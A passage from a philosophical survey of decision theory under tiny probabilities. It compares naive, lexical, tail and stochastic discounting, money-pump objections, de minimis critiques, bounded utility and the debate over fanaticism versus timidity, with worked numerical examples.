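Naive discounting has a second fault, which remains even if everyone agrees on how to describe a prospect. Suppose an agent can take a free ticket that wins $1,000,000 in one state and nothing in any other, and the probability of that state is below her threshold. She ignores the win and values the ticket at zero, so, as Kosonen points out, she is indifferent between having the ticket and not having it.

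This violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state. The ticket can't leave the agent worse off and might make her rich. Kosonen quotes the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell: "if dominance reasoning is wrong, then I don't want to be right". People compare prospects because they want things to turn out well, and a dominant option turns out at least as well whatever happens.

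Monton replies that expected utility theory violates the principle too. If a dart has zero probability of hitting a particular point, a prize for hitting that point adds nothing to the expected utility of throwing it. This shows that the principle needs care when a state has zero probability, but it does little to excuse violations when the probability is positive. For example, an agent with a threshold of 1% would see no value in a free ticket that wins one time in 200.

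### Why tie-breakers aren't enough

The obvious repair is to use the ignored outcomes to break ties. Kosonen calls this *lexical discounting*. The agent first compares prospects by naive discounting and, if they are equal, compares their ordinary expected utilities. She then takes the free ticket, because its small chance of $1,000,000 gives it a higher expected utility than refusing it.

A tie-breaker didn't help in Beckstead and Thomas's mild headache example, but neither prospect there dominated the other. Kosonen gives a case in which lexical discounting does violate statewise dominance. In that case, the threshold is 3%, and utility equals the amount of money.

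| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Prospect A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Prospect B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The two prospects differ only in state 2, where B pays $90 more, so B is better by statewise dominance. But the agent ignores the $100 prize in both, because its probability is 1% in A and 2% in B. She then rescales what remains:

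A: 0.50 × 10 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 5.05

B: 0.49 × 10 ÷ 0.98 = 5.00

A ranks higher, so there is no tie to break. Raising the prize in state 2 from $10 to $100 makes the prospect look worse, because the agent counted that state as a win when the prize was $10 and ignores it now that the prize is $100. She would make the same mistake if the prize rose to $1,000,000.

A defender could require the agent to discard every dominated option before discounting. Kosonen thinks this works but seems ad hoc, although she allows that some people may find the better fit with intuition worth the extra complexity. It also does not help with the outcome individuation problem.

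### Trimming a fixed amount from each end

*Tail discounting*, which Kosonen credits to Beckstead and Thomas, solves both problems. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed amount of probability at each end, instead of comparing each outcome's probability to a threshold.

We can picture the outcomes laid side by side along a strip one metre long, with the worst on the left and the best on the right. Each outcome takes up a share of the strip equal to its probability, so an outcome with a 2% chance takes up two centimetres. With a threshold t below one half, the agent then does three things.

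1. She cuts a length t from the left end of the strip and a length t from the right end.
2. She divides each remaining length by 1 − 2t, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.
3. She works out expected utility from the new probabilities.

If two prospects come out equal, she compares their ordinary expected utilities, as in lexical discounting.

In the lottery with a 2% chance of losing 1,000 and a 98% chance of gaining 10, let t be 1% again. Cutting one centimetre from the left removes half of the loss. Cutting one centimetre from the right reduces the gain from 98% to 97%. The value is

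(0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.97 × 10) ÷ 0.98 ≈ −0.31.

If the agent divides the loss into losses of 998, 999, 1,001 and 1,002, each with a probability of 0.5%, the left-hand cut removes the two largest:

(0.005 × (−998) + 0.005 × (−999) + 0.97 × 10) ÷ 0.98 ≈ −0.29.

She should refuse to play under either description, whereas naive discounting told her to accept once she had split the loss.

The rule has to be able to drop part of an outcome's probability and keep the rest. Kosonen also states a looser version, in which the agent keeps or drops whole outcomes. Under that version, the agent keeps the entire 2% loss when it is a single outcome and values the lottery at −10.2. When there are four losses, the agent drops only the largest, and the value rises to about −5.2. The looser version therefore brings back some of the dependence on detail that the exact version removes.

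### Why ranking removes the problem

An outcome's place on the strip depends on the total probability of everything worse than it, not on how many outcomes share that probability. If the agent divides a disaster into a thousand equally bad versions, together they fill the same stretch of the strip as the original, and the cuts fall in the same places.

The same reasoning can be put as a formula. Let Q(x) be the utility found at distance x from the left end of the strip. Then

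value = (1 ÷ (1 − 2t)) × ∫ Q(x) dx, with x running from t to 1 − t.

Dividing an outcome without changing its utility leaves Q unchanged, and so leaves the value unchanged.

A finer description usually also reveals small differences in utility, which affect the result only slightly. If a new description changes each utility by at most d, then each point on the ranked strip rises or falls by at most d, and so does the average. In the lottery, splitting the loss changed utilities by at most 2 and the value by less than 0.02, whereas under naive discounting the same split changed the value by about 20.

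This method also handles continuous outcomes. If the loss were equally likely to be any amount between 998 and 1,002, the agent would cut off the worse half and value the lottery at about −0.30. She always ignores a total probability of exactly 2t, so a low threshold now ensures that she ignores only a small total probability.

The agent can still go wrong by describing a prospect too coarsely. Under tail discounting with t at 1 in 500, the gamble with a 0.001 chance of 10,000 and a 0.5 chance of 10 is worth about 5. If she merges both prizes into "a win" with an average utility of 29.9, it is worth about 15, because the jackpot's value is now spread over the whole of the win and only a small part of it is cut off. She can easily avoid this error by separating any two outcomes whenever she prefers one to the other, however slightly. Under naive discounting, this standard let her ignore a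 10% risk of extinction, which tail discounting does not allow.

The rule also gives the intended results in the familiar cases. Pascal keeps his wallet because the mugger's reward is at the far right of the strip, where even a tiny cut removes it. When t is 1 in 10,000, the St. Petersburg game is worth about $13.36, close to its value under naive discounting.

Trimming also respects statewise dominance. In Kosonen's four-state example, with t at 3%, A and B both have a trimmed average of about 5.11, and the tie-breaker favours B. In general, if one prospect is at least as good as another in every state, its ranked strip is at least as high at every point, so its trimmed average can't be lower. If the averages are equal, the tie-breaker, ordinary expected utility, favours the dominant prospect, provided that both expected utilities are finite and the states in which it is better have positive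 probability.

However, tail discounting can give advice that is consistent but bad. The agent turned down the lottery only narrowly, even though its ordinary expected utility is −10.2. If the chance of the loss falls from 2% to 1.9%, the lottery is worth about 0.7 under tail discounting, so she should play, although its expected utility is still about −9.2. If the chance is 1% or less, she ignores the loss completely, however large it is.

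Boris and Doris also pose a slight problem here. With a threshold of 0.003 and a utility of −100 for each death, Boris's launch is worth about −0.07 and Doris's about 0.03, so he should not launch but she may. Her launch has the higher value because its worst outcomes are slightly worse than those of his, so the cut removes slightly more harm. This difference is much less alarming than the gap of 40 under naive discounting, because two almost identical prospects now have almost identical values, which happen to fall on either side of zero. But it is still odd for her launch to come out better, since the expected number of deaths is the same.

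### Weighting by rank in economics

Economists had a similar problem when they tried to describe how people actually choose. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's original prospect theory, published in 1979, weights each outcome according to its own probability, so splitting an outcome still changes its total weight. Unlike naive discounting, the theory generally gives small probabilities more than their proportional share of weight.

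Suppose that utility equals money, and that a 2% chance has a weight of 0.04 and a 1% chance a weight of 0.03. A 2% chance of $100 then contributes 4 to the value of a gamble. Replacing it with a 1% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of $99 raises the contribution to 5.97. By these weights, a person should prefer the second gamble, even though one of its prizes is smaller and nothing else about it is better.

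The economist John Quiggin proposed weighting outcomes by rank instead, and Tversky and Kahneman adopted the idea in 1992 in a revised version of their theory. In the simplest form, the weight of an outcome o is

W(chance of o or better) − W(chance of better than o),

where W is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the chance of something better than o is b, and o itself has a probability of p + q. Its weight is W(b + p + q) − W(b). If someone splits o into parts with probabilities p and q, their weights are

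W(b + p) − W(b) and W(b + p + q) − W(b + p).

When these are added, W(b + p) cancels out and the total is the original weight. This holds for any W, so a theory can give small probabilities more or less than their share of weight without making its advice depend on how finely a risk is described. As shown earlier, this is impossible if an outcome's weight depends only on its own probability.

Tail discounting belongs to this family. Its W is 0 until the chance reaches t, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 1 − t and stays there.

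Kosonen describes a related method called *stochastic discounting*. The agent takes the smallest possible gain and multiplies it by the chance of gaining at least that much. She then adds the difference between that gain and the next largest, multiplied by the chance of gaining at least the larger amount, and so on until the chance falls below the threshold. She treats losses the same way. This caps the extremes rather than removing them, so a very improbable gain counts as if it were only as large as the biggest gain she can't ignore.

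In the 2% lottery, this gives about −10.2 whether or not the agent splits the loss, which is almost exactly the ordinary expected utility. That is a clear advantage over tail discounting, which ignored half of a serious risk. The disadvantage is a sudden jump at the threshold. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 counts in full but a 0.99% chance counts for nothing, whereas under tail discounting the part that counts shrinks gradually to zero. Stochastic discounting also needs a neutral point to separate gains from losses, and Kosonen's example shows that the choice of point matters. An agent with no money ignores a 1% chance of losing $1,000 if her threshold is 2%. If she has $2,000 and measures everything from zero wealth, she has to count the loss, because it would leave her with $1,000, still a positive amount.

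### The cost: Independence

Any rule that departs from expected utility theory must violate at least one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Tail discounting violates Independence in a way Kosonen finds especially troubling.

Her example can be restated as two gambles on a machine that draws a number from 1 to 100. The threshold is 1%, and utility again equals money.

| Number drawn | Safe gamble | Risky gamble |
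|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | −$1,000,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $1 | $1 |

The cut at the bottom removes the whole loss from the risky gamble, so the agent values that gamble at $1. The same cut removes only half of the safe gamble's 2% chance of getting nothing, so she values the safe gamble at 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or about $0.99. She therefore prefers the risky gamble, which means accepting a 1% chance of losing a million dollars, or any larger sum, to raise her chance of winning one dollar from 98% to 99%.

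Both gambles pay $1 on any number from 3 to 100, so by Independence her preference should depend only on their outcomes on 1 and 2. But if she learns that the number is 1 or 2, she has to choose between getting nothing for certain and an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1,000,000. A 50% risk is far above the threshold, so she sensibly chooses to get nothing, which reverses her earlier preference.

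### Kosonen's money pump

A *money pump* is a series of offers that an agent's preferences lead her to accept, even though accepting them all is certain to leave her worse off. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that such preferences are irrational. Kosonen's adaptation of one by Johan Gustafsson works as follows with the two gambles above.

1. The agent holds the risky gamble. An exploiter offers to exchange it for the same gamble minus one cent, with no further choices.
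2. If she declines, the machine reveals whether the number is above 2. If it is, she receives $1 and the game ends.
3. If the number is 1 or 2, the exploiter offers to exchange her even chance of winning $1 or losing $1,000,000 for nothing at all.

The agent knows all this in advance and reasons backwards from the last step. She would accept the exchange in step 3, so declining the first offer would in effect leave her with the safe gamble, which she values at $0.9898. Accepting it leaves her with the risky gamble minus a cent, which she values at $0.99, so she pays the cent.

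If she had declined both offers, she would have had the same gamble for free, so she is a cent worse off whatever number comes up. Kosonen also notes, following the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, that the agent has paid to have a choice taken away. If the number is 1 or 2, she can no longer escape the risk of losing a million dollars.

She might object that she never had the free option, because she knew she would make the exchange in step 3. Kosonen replies that this doesn't help, because the pump is a test of her preferences. She can't defend her preferences by saying that anyone who has them is bound to pay for something they could otherwise have kept for free.

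### Possible escapes

The agent could avoid this pump through *myopic choice*, which means taking whichever option looks best at the moment without planning ahead. She turns down the first offer because the risky gamble is better than the same gamble minus a cent, and later makes the exchange in step 3 if it comes up. But the exploiter can reverse the order. He starts her with the safe gamble and offers the risky one for a cent. If the number is 1 or 2, he then lets her exchange her gamble at no charge. She accepts both offers and ends up with the safe gamble minus a cent. Ignoring one's own future choices is also a bad policy for other reasons.

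Under *resolute choice*, she makes a plan at the start and keeps to it. She plans to decline both offers, so no one gets any money out of her. But if the number is 1 or 2, she has to keep an even chance of losing a million dollars when she could avoid any loss. A defender of resolute choice can say that a choice may be reasonable as part of a plan even if it would be foolish by itself. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view allows this one. The problem gets worse if the event in step 3 has a probability of 1.01% and the loss follows in 99% of cases. The total chance of the loss is then just under 1%, so the plan still looks best in advance, but if the event happens, she has to go ahead with an almost certain disaster.

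Kosonen adds that the problem doesn't depend on resolute choice. If the agent could lock in her later decision at the start for free, she would. She would commit herself to the even chance of a disaster before receiving free information that she would want to act on.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a policy called *self-regulation* for a different kind of money pump. An agent who follows this policy avoids options that may lead her to a result she would reject in a direct choice among everything available. Kosonen adapts it to plans. It doesn't help the agent choose here, because both initial options lead to results she would reject. Declining leads to the safe gamble, and accepting leads to the risky gamble minus a cent.

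The agent could also adopt a narrower policy of never following a plan that she could have followed for less money. She then declines the first offer and ends up with the safe gamble, which most people would say is the right result. But she thinks the safe gamble is worse than what she would have got by paying, so it is hard to see why she should find the policy attractive. The exploiter can also get round the policy by slightly changing the probabilities in his offer, so that it is no longer the same gamble at a higher price.

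All of this looks worse at a threshold of 1% than at the lower thresholds people have seriously proposed, but lowering the threshold doesn't stop the pump. With Monton's figure of 1 in 2 quadrillion as the threshold, a fair coin can decide whether the agent reaches the last step. She gets $1 on tails. On heads she can choose nothing, or $1 with a 1 in a quadrillion chance of losing $10 quadrillion instead. Before the toss, the total chance of the loss is 1 in 2 quadrillion, so she ignores it. She values the gamble at $1 if she will take the risk on heads, but at only about 50 cents if she will choose nothing. After heads, the chance of the loss is twice her threshold, so half of it counts. That makes the expected loss about $5, and she chooses nothing. The exploiter can therefore charge her almost 50 cents.

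Resolute choice looks much better in this version. The agent only has to run a risk of 1 in a quadrillion for a dollar, and anyone attracted to a threshold probably thinks that is fine. Kosonen's objection is strongest when reaching the last step is about as improbable as the threshold, because the agent may then face an even chance of disaster. A theory of ideal rationality should cover that case even though she will almost certainly never be in it, and a resolute agent who does get there can offer very little defence of her choice.

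Kosonen cites work by Russell and Yoaav Isaacs showing that expected utility maximizers with unbounded utilities violate versions of Independence that mix infinitely many prospects, which exposes them to money pumps too. Vulnerability to money pumps therefore can't by itself decide between tail discounting and unbounded expected utility. The risky gamble is stronger evidence against tail discounting, because an agent who takes it accepts a possible loss of any size for a trivial gain, even when no one is trying to exploit them.

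### Cibinel's dilemma

In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, named after Nicolaus Bernoulli, Cibinel (2023) argues that no way of ignoring improbable outcomes is satisfactory. Cibinel starts from lotteries in which every outcome is improbable but none should be ignored, like the raffle with 10,000 numbered mugs. A defender of discounting needs a procedure for telling these harmless cases from those the threshold was designed for. Cibinel claims that any such procedure leads either to fanatical verdicts as bad as those of ordinary expected utility theory or to *cyclic* preferences, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

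Ranking the outcomes is one such procedure, and two versions of tail discounting that Kosonen describes illustrate the two sides of the dilemma.

In the standard version, the agent ranks everything that might happen to her, including things unrelated to her decision. Kosonen notes that this can lead Pascal to pay the mugger after all. Suppose Pascal's threshold is 1 in 10,000, and he thinks he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to Heaven, which would be even better than the 1,000 quadrillion happy days on offer. Heaven then occupies the right-hand end of the strip, and the cut removes only a tenth of it. The mugger's reward lies further to the left, in the part that remains, so it adds its full 100 expected days and Pascal hands over his wallet. His decision then depends on a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion, which the threshold was supposed to prevent.

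To avoid this, the agent could rank the *differences* her choice makes. In each state, she subtracts the utility of one option from the utility of the other, and trims the largest differences in either direction. Pascal's chance of heaven is the same whether he pays or not, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The mugger's reward becomes an extreme difference with a tiny probability, so Pascal ignores it and keeps his wallet.

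But comparing options two at a time can produce a cycle. Suppose the threshold is 1%, a machine again draws a number from 1 to 100, and three tickets give the following amounts of utility.

| Number drawn | Ticket A | Ticket B | Ticket C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 3 to 100 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

- A against B: B is better by 1,000 on one number, which the agent trims. A is better by 1 on almost all the others, so she prefers A.
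- B against C: C is better by 1,000 on one number, which she trims. B is better by 1 on almost all the others, so she prefers B.
- C against A: C is better by 1,000 on *two* numbers, and she can trim only one of them. The other adds 10 to C's side, against a little under 2 for A, so she prefers C.

If she starts with C, she will pay a little to exchange it for B, a little more to exchange B for A, and more again to get C back. The standard version avoids the cycle by assigning each ticket its own value, about 10.2 for C, 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B.

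Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that looking ahead isn't enough for an agent to stop this. An earlier pump also worked against agents who reason backwards from the end, but only if the agent kept trusting her future rationality even at points she could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump avoids that assumption, because at every step an agent who reasons backwards would choose a move that ends the series.

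Measuring every option against one fixed baseline would also prevent the cycle, since each option would again have a single value. The baseline can't be whatever the agent currently holds, because it would then change when she trades and the cycle would return. She would also need a reason for choosing one fixed baseline over another, much as a defender of naive discounting needed a reason for choosing one partition.

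Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, which cites Cibinel's article, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent uses a threshold. Tarsney argues that nobody can reject fanaticism in full generality while accepting three very plausible principles: that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. If he is right, avoiding fanaticism completely requires giving up one of these principles, not just finding a better threshold. Putting a ceiling on utility would most naturally mean giving up the third.

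## The case against any threshold

Tail discounting makes the verdict almost independent of how an agent describes a risk, but it still uses a threshold, and several critics think any threshold is a mistake. Their objections would apply even if everyone agreed on one partition. But without a threshold, an agent must either find another reason to refuse Pascal's mugger or pay him.

### Local and global decisions

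In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that a de minimis rule has no place in a theory of how people should choose. They first argue that a sensible threshold has to depend on how many people bear the risk. The philosopher Martin Peterson wrote that no one seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion is negligible, but if 10²⁰ people each ran that risk, about 100 million of them would die.

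Suppose a de minimis rule treats a 1 in a million risk of death as negligible when it falls on no more than 10,000 people. A new chemical would impose that risk on everyone in a country of 10 million, made up of 1,000 towns with 10,000 residents each. If each town council applies the rule to its own residents, every council ignores the risk. Yet the chemical will kill about ten people across the country, and the chance that it kills nobody is less than 1 in 20,000. A de minimis rule is meant to let people ignore risks that almost certainly won't make a difference, but this one leads the councils to ignore a risk that is almost certain to kill someone.

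Applying the rule to the whole population instead would require a regulator to consider everyone the chemical might affect in the future, together with the other chemicals that people will introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that nobody with limited time and information can do this. A global rule therefore doesn't save effort, and Adler considered saving effort the best argument for having a cut-off.

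Aviation regulators use something in between, a total for each type of airplane. Aven and Seif have also defended the de minimis principle as useful in practice. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022) responds to them. An agency may well find a cut-off useful, but that doesn't make it part of ideal rationality. Martin Smith's proposal, which is meant as a contribution to decision theory, is to ignore abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) object to this too, because it still relies on a de minimis principle.

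Councils that maximise expected utility can avoid the dilemma. Each one counts 0.01 expected deaths among its own residents and approves the chemical only if the local benefit outweighs this. If every council approves, the national benefit outweighs ten expected deaths, even though nobody has added up the national figures. This works only if each death counts equally, however many others there are.

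### Differences between ignored risks

Barrington objects that an agent who ignores two risks also ignores the difference between them. In his example, a clinician mixes a chemical into an ordinary dose of vaccine to watch it turn pink, which makes it a hundred times as likely to kill the patient, raising the risk from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million. If her threshold is 1 in 500,000, she ignores both risks and has no reason to prefer an ordinary dose to the pink one.

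The tie-breaker in tail discounting fixes this, because the ordinary vaccine has the higher expected utility. But it helps only when everything else is exactly equal. If the pink dose is a cent cheaper, the clinician should inject it under tail discounting. She would then save one cent by accepting an extra risk that amounts to an expected loss of $9.90, if we value a life at $10 million.

She would be just as insensitive to how bad an ignored outcome is. In another of Barrington's cases, a surgeon can treat a patient's depression with either of two implants. Each has a 49.9% chance of curing the patient and a 0.2% chance of paralysing her. If paralysis occurs, the first implant also leaves her depressed, while the second still cures her depression. A surgeon who ignores the 0.2% risk is indifferent between them. A rule against choosing dominated options doesn't help, because the implants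 suit patients with different genes, so each is better than the other in some state.

Barrington imagines a car with a device that sets off all the world's nuclear warheads if the car hits someone. Suppose the chance of hitting someone on the way to work is 1 in 10 million. If the warheads would kill all 8 billion people alive, each trip to work causes 800 expected deaths. But a commuter who ignores risks of that size should choose this car over a normal one if its seats are slightly more comfortable.

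Barrington's last objection is that a threshold can make someone refuse a very good bet. A man has promised not to play the trumpet when his housemate Leonard is at home. Leonard is a fire chief who sleeps at home on one random night a year, so the chance that he is there tonight is 1 in 365. The man's threshold is 1 in 350, so he ignores the possibility and gets out his trumpet. A billionaire friend then offers him a bet in which he wins $1 billion if Leonard is at home and pays one cent if not. The bet is worth about $2.7 million on average. But the man is ignoring the only case in which he wins, so he treats the bet as a certain loss of one cent and refuses.

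He could use a different threshold for each act, but acts can be combined. Suppose he can play a gold trumpet, which commits him to the bet, or a silver one, which doesn't. If he ignores the possibility that Leonard is home, playing the gold trumpet costs him a cent for nothing. If he counts it, he must also count the risk of breaking his promise, which he regards as absolutely forbidden. This last problem arises only for absolute duties. Someone who puts a finite value on keeping the promise could count both possibilities and play the gold trumpet, but then he wouldn't be ignoring either possibility.

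The objection about bets is much weaker against a low threshold. Someone with Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion would refuse to pay a cent for a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of a fortune, which is what a defender of thresholds wants. She would have to refuse even in a fair lottery with known odds, but that is a modest drawback. Lowering the threshold does less to answer the objection about severity. However small the probability, an outcome could be bad enough to matter, unless there is a limit to how bad outcomes can be.

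### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to show what any theory must accept, with or without a threshold. God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and she dies that night.

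Each trade seems well worth making, but making all of them seems mad. Any theory that ranks prospects like these must have at least one of three features:

- Recklessness: a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than any sure payoff. This is essentially what fanaticism implies about gains.
- Timidity: at some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability.
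- Intransitivity: one prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always offer a better ticket with a slightly lower probability, and by repeating this he can make the probability as low as he likes. If each trade cuts the probability by 0.1% of its current value, about 36,800 trades take it below 1 in 10 quadrillion, Pascal's estimate for the mugger. If "better than" is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

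Few people find intransitive preferences attractive. A woman who preferred each new ticket to the one before, but preferred the first ticket to the last, would be open to a money pump, in which she pays for each trade and ends up with the ticket she started with.

Theories with a threshold are extremely timid. Under tail discounting, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it, however close the two probabilities are. The threshold also stops the woman too late to help her much. If she values every year equally and her threshold is 1 in 10,000, she makes 9,205 trades before she stops, and her ticket then has barely more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of working.

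### A ceiling on utility

Another way to be timid is to put a ceiling on utility. Suppose the utility of d extra happy days is

u(d) = d ÷ (d + 10,000).

One happy day is worth about 0.0001 and 10,000 days are worth 0.5, but no number of days is worth as much as 1. A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of whatever the mugger promises therefore adds less than 1 in 10 quadrillion to Pascal's expected utility. The day his wallet would buy is worth a trillion times as much, so he keeps the wallet. No promise could persuade him unless he thought the mugger had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping his word.

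Pascal still maximises expected utility and ignores no probability, however small, so splitting an outcome leaves the total unchanged. The woman with the ticket also does much better with this utility function, because she stops after five trades with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 happy years.

Unlike unbounded utility, a ceiling on utility also fits the standard axioms. If utility is unbounded, any nonzero chance of playing the St. Petersburg game has infinite expected utility. No gamble between playing it and getting nothing is then exactly as good as a single happy day, which violates Continuity.

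But the ceiling has to be low enough to stop Pascal from paying. If it were 10²⁰ times the value of one happy day, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of coming close to it would be worth nearly 10,000 happy days, and he would still pay. Kosonen notes that a high enough ceiling leads to much the same choices as none at all. Deciding how high to set the ceiling is at least as hard as choosing a threshold.

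The main cost is insensitivity to differences between very large payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas compare two prospects that depend on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Prospect B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, all the extra years in B are worth less than avoiding one more second of misery, so A is better. Tail discounting does better here because no tiny probabilities are involved, and it roughly agrees with ordinary expected value when probabilities are moderate.

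A person might accept a ceiling on the value of her own happy days, since a life of 10⁸⁰ years could become monotonous. A ceiling is harder to accept when the payoffs are other people's lives, because the millionth person saved has as much to lose as the first. Kosonen also argues that if the value of a population is the sum of its members' well-being, a ceiling on utility can lead an agent to choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

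With a ceiling on value, the value of helping people also depends on how much good there is elsewhere. If the good in distant galaxies already brings the total close to the ceiling, lifting hundreds of millions of people on Earth out of poverty adds almost nothing. This affects a choice only if it shrinks the value of some options more than others. Beckstead and Thomas describe such a case, which the following numbers illustrate.

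Let u(n) = n ÷ (n + 10,000) be the utility of a world with a net total of n good lives. Utopia has 10,000 inhabitants, and its historians put the total so far, including everyone alive, at 990,000. There is a 1% chance that they are wrong and that past horrors cancel out all the good, leaving a total of zero. One policy would give every inhabitant a benefit worth a hundredth of a good life if the historians are right. Another would give the same benefit to only 200 people, and only if the historians are wrong. The second policy has about twice the expected utility of the first, although its expected benefit is about 5,000 times smaller. An agent who adopted a ceiling on utility to stop unlikely possibilities from deciding what she does would therefore be letting a 1% possibility decide which policy she chooses.

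### Accepting fanaticism

An agent can accept that utility is unbounded and maximise its expectation instead of setting a limit. Splitting an outcome then makes no difference, but she has to accept fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues, without assuming expected utility theory, that accepting fanaticism is better than the alternatives.

Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. One charity would use the money to save one person from malaria for certain. The other does speculative research into a form of matter that might support conscious minds in the distant future, and donating to it has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the research even if that chance is as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and Wilkinson admits that this goes against his own intuition.

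Wilkinson doesn't trust that intuition, because people often treat small probabilities as zero when they clearly shouldn't. In one experiment, people were as likely to convict a defendant on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, participants wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason to distrust intuitions about probabilities of 1%, but they don't show that fanaticism is true, so he also needs arguments for it.

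One of these uses a principle he calls *Scale Independence*. Under this principle, if one prospect is at least as good as another, it stays so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose fanaticism is false. Then for some tiny probability p and some sure value v, a chance p of any finite value, however large, is no better than v. There are two possibilities.

- A chance p of something large enough is better than some smaller sure value. Multiplying everything by the same number can raise that smaller value to v or more. The chance is then no longer better, which violates Scale Independence.
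- A chance p of any value, however large, is no better than any positive sure value, however small. Then as the probability rises from p to 1 in tiny steps, there must be a step where no value at the lower probability is better than any positive value at the higher one. An almost imperceptible change in probability therefore matters more than any difference in value.

Bounded utility has the first problem and a threshold has the second. If the earlier formula measures the value of saving lives, an even chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than saving 100 for certain, but an even chance of saving a million is worse than saving 100,000 for certain. The only difference between the two choices is that the numbers of lives are a thousand times larger in the second. This reversal would be reasonable for money, because extra money is worth less to people the more they have. Wilkinson thinks it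 is unreasonable for moral value, because another identical life always adds the same amount. The argument is strong for anyone who agrees that the value of lives adds up, but someone who puts a ceiling on that value will reject the premise.

His strangest argument, the *Indology Objection*, applies to theories with a threshold. Suppose a donor thinks saving one life for certain is at least as good as a chance p of saving any finite number of lives. She wants the world to have as much total value as possible, past and future, but doesn't know how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilisation contained. If she is uncertain enough, saving one life hardly affects the probability that the total reaches any given level. A chance p of saving enormously many lives raises that probability at least as much for every level, and more for some, so it is hard to deny that the long shot is better.

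But suppose she could spend years studying the Indus Valley and find out exactly how much value it had. Whatever she found, she would add that value to every outcome and again conclude that the long shot is no better than the sure life. She therefore has to prefer the long shot now, even though she knows that learning more would change her mind.

The example requires an extraordinary amount of uncertainty. For the bell-shaped distributions Wilkinson uses, the width must be at least the sure value divided by p. If the sure value is one life and p is 1 in 10 quadrillion, the width must be at least 10 quadrillion lives, far more than anyone could reasonably be unsure about when considering a Bronze Age civilisation. He cites Tarsney's argument that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets could be great enough for p as low as 1 in a billion, and probably much lower. The objection is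 therefore serious for someone who adds up value across the whole universe, but has little force against someone who considers only the effects of her own choice.

Fanaticism has serious problems of its own. If an agent holds tickets to two separate St. Petersburg games whose prizes are measured in units of utility, she will prefer the unplayed second ticket to any prize the first game gives her, because every prize is finite. Yet the tickets are equally good before anyone flips a coin. Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem extends beyond expected utility theory. Anyone who accepts recklessness, transitivity and a weak form of statewise dominance must say that some prospect is better than every one of its possible outcomes.

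A reckless agent also has to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, such as eternal happiness, to any finite good, however small the chance. She already prefers a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff to any sure finite good, and the same chance of an infinite payoff is at least as good. To talk her out of pursuing eternal happiness, someone would have to show that it was impossible, not just very improbable.

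### In defence of timidity

Defenders of a threshold can fairly reply that every option here has an unwelcome implication. Kosonen concludes that we must give up some intuitively compelling principle of rationality, and Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about rejecting fanaticism. Objections like Barrington's therefore show that a threshold has unwelcome implications, but refuting it would require showing that these are worse than the implications of the alternatives.

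*In Defense of Timidity*, a recent paper, argues that recklessness has greater drawbacks than timidity. It sets bounded utility aside because additional lives don't seem to decline in value. It proposes tail discounting with a *range* in place of a single threshold, on the grounds that "tiny probability" is a vague term, like "tall". A six-foot man is tall in most company but not among professional basketball players. Similarly, whether a probability is small enough to ignore can depend on the other options available.

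In the paper's example, the usual threshold is 1 in a trillion, and the range runs from 1 in a billion to 1 in a quadrillion. Agents never ignore a probability above the range and always ignore one below it. Within the range, they may move the threshold to avoid a bad result. Suppose one option has a 1.01 in a trillion chance of saving one life, and another has a 0.99 in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives. The first option is better under a fixed threshold, but an agent with a range can lower the threshold until both chances count, and then choose the second.

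This removes the sudden jump at 1 in a trillion but creates another at the bottom of the range. If the two probabilities were just above and just below 1 in a quadrillion, the agent would again have to choose the single life. A defender could make the edges of the range vague as well. But a threshold that depends on the available options can also violate Irrelevant Alternatives, as it did when the blue vaccine became available.

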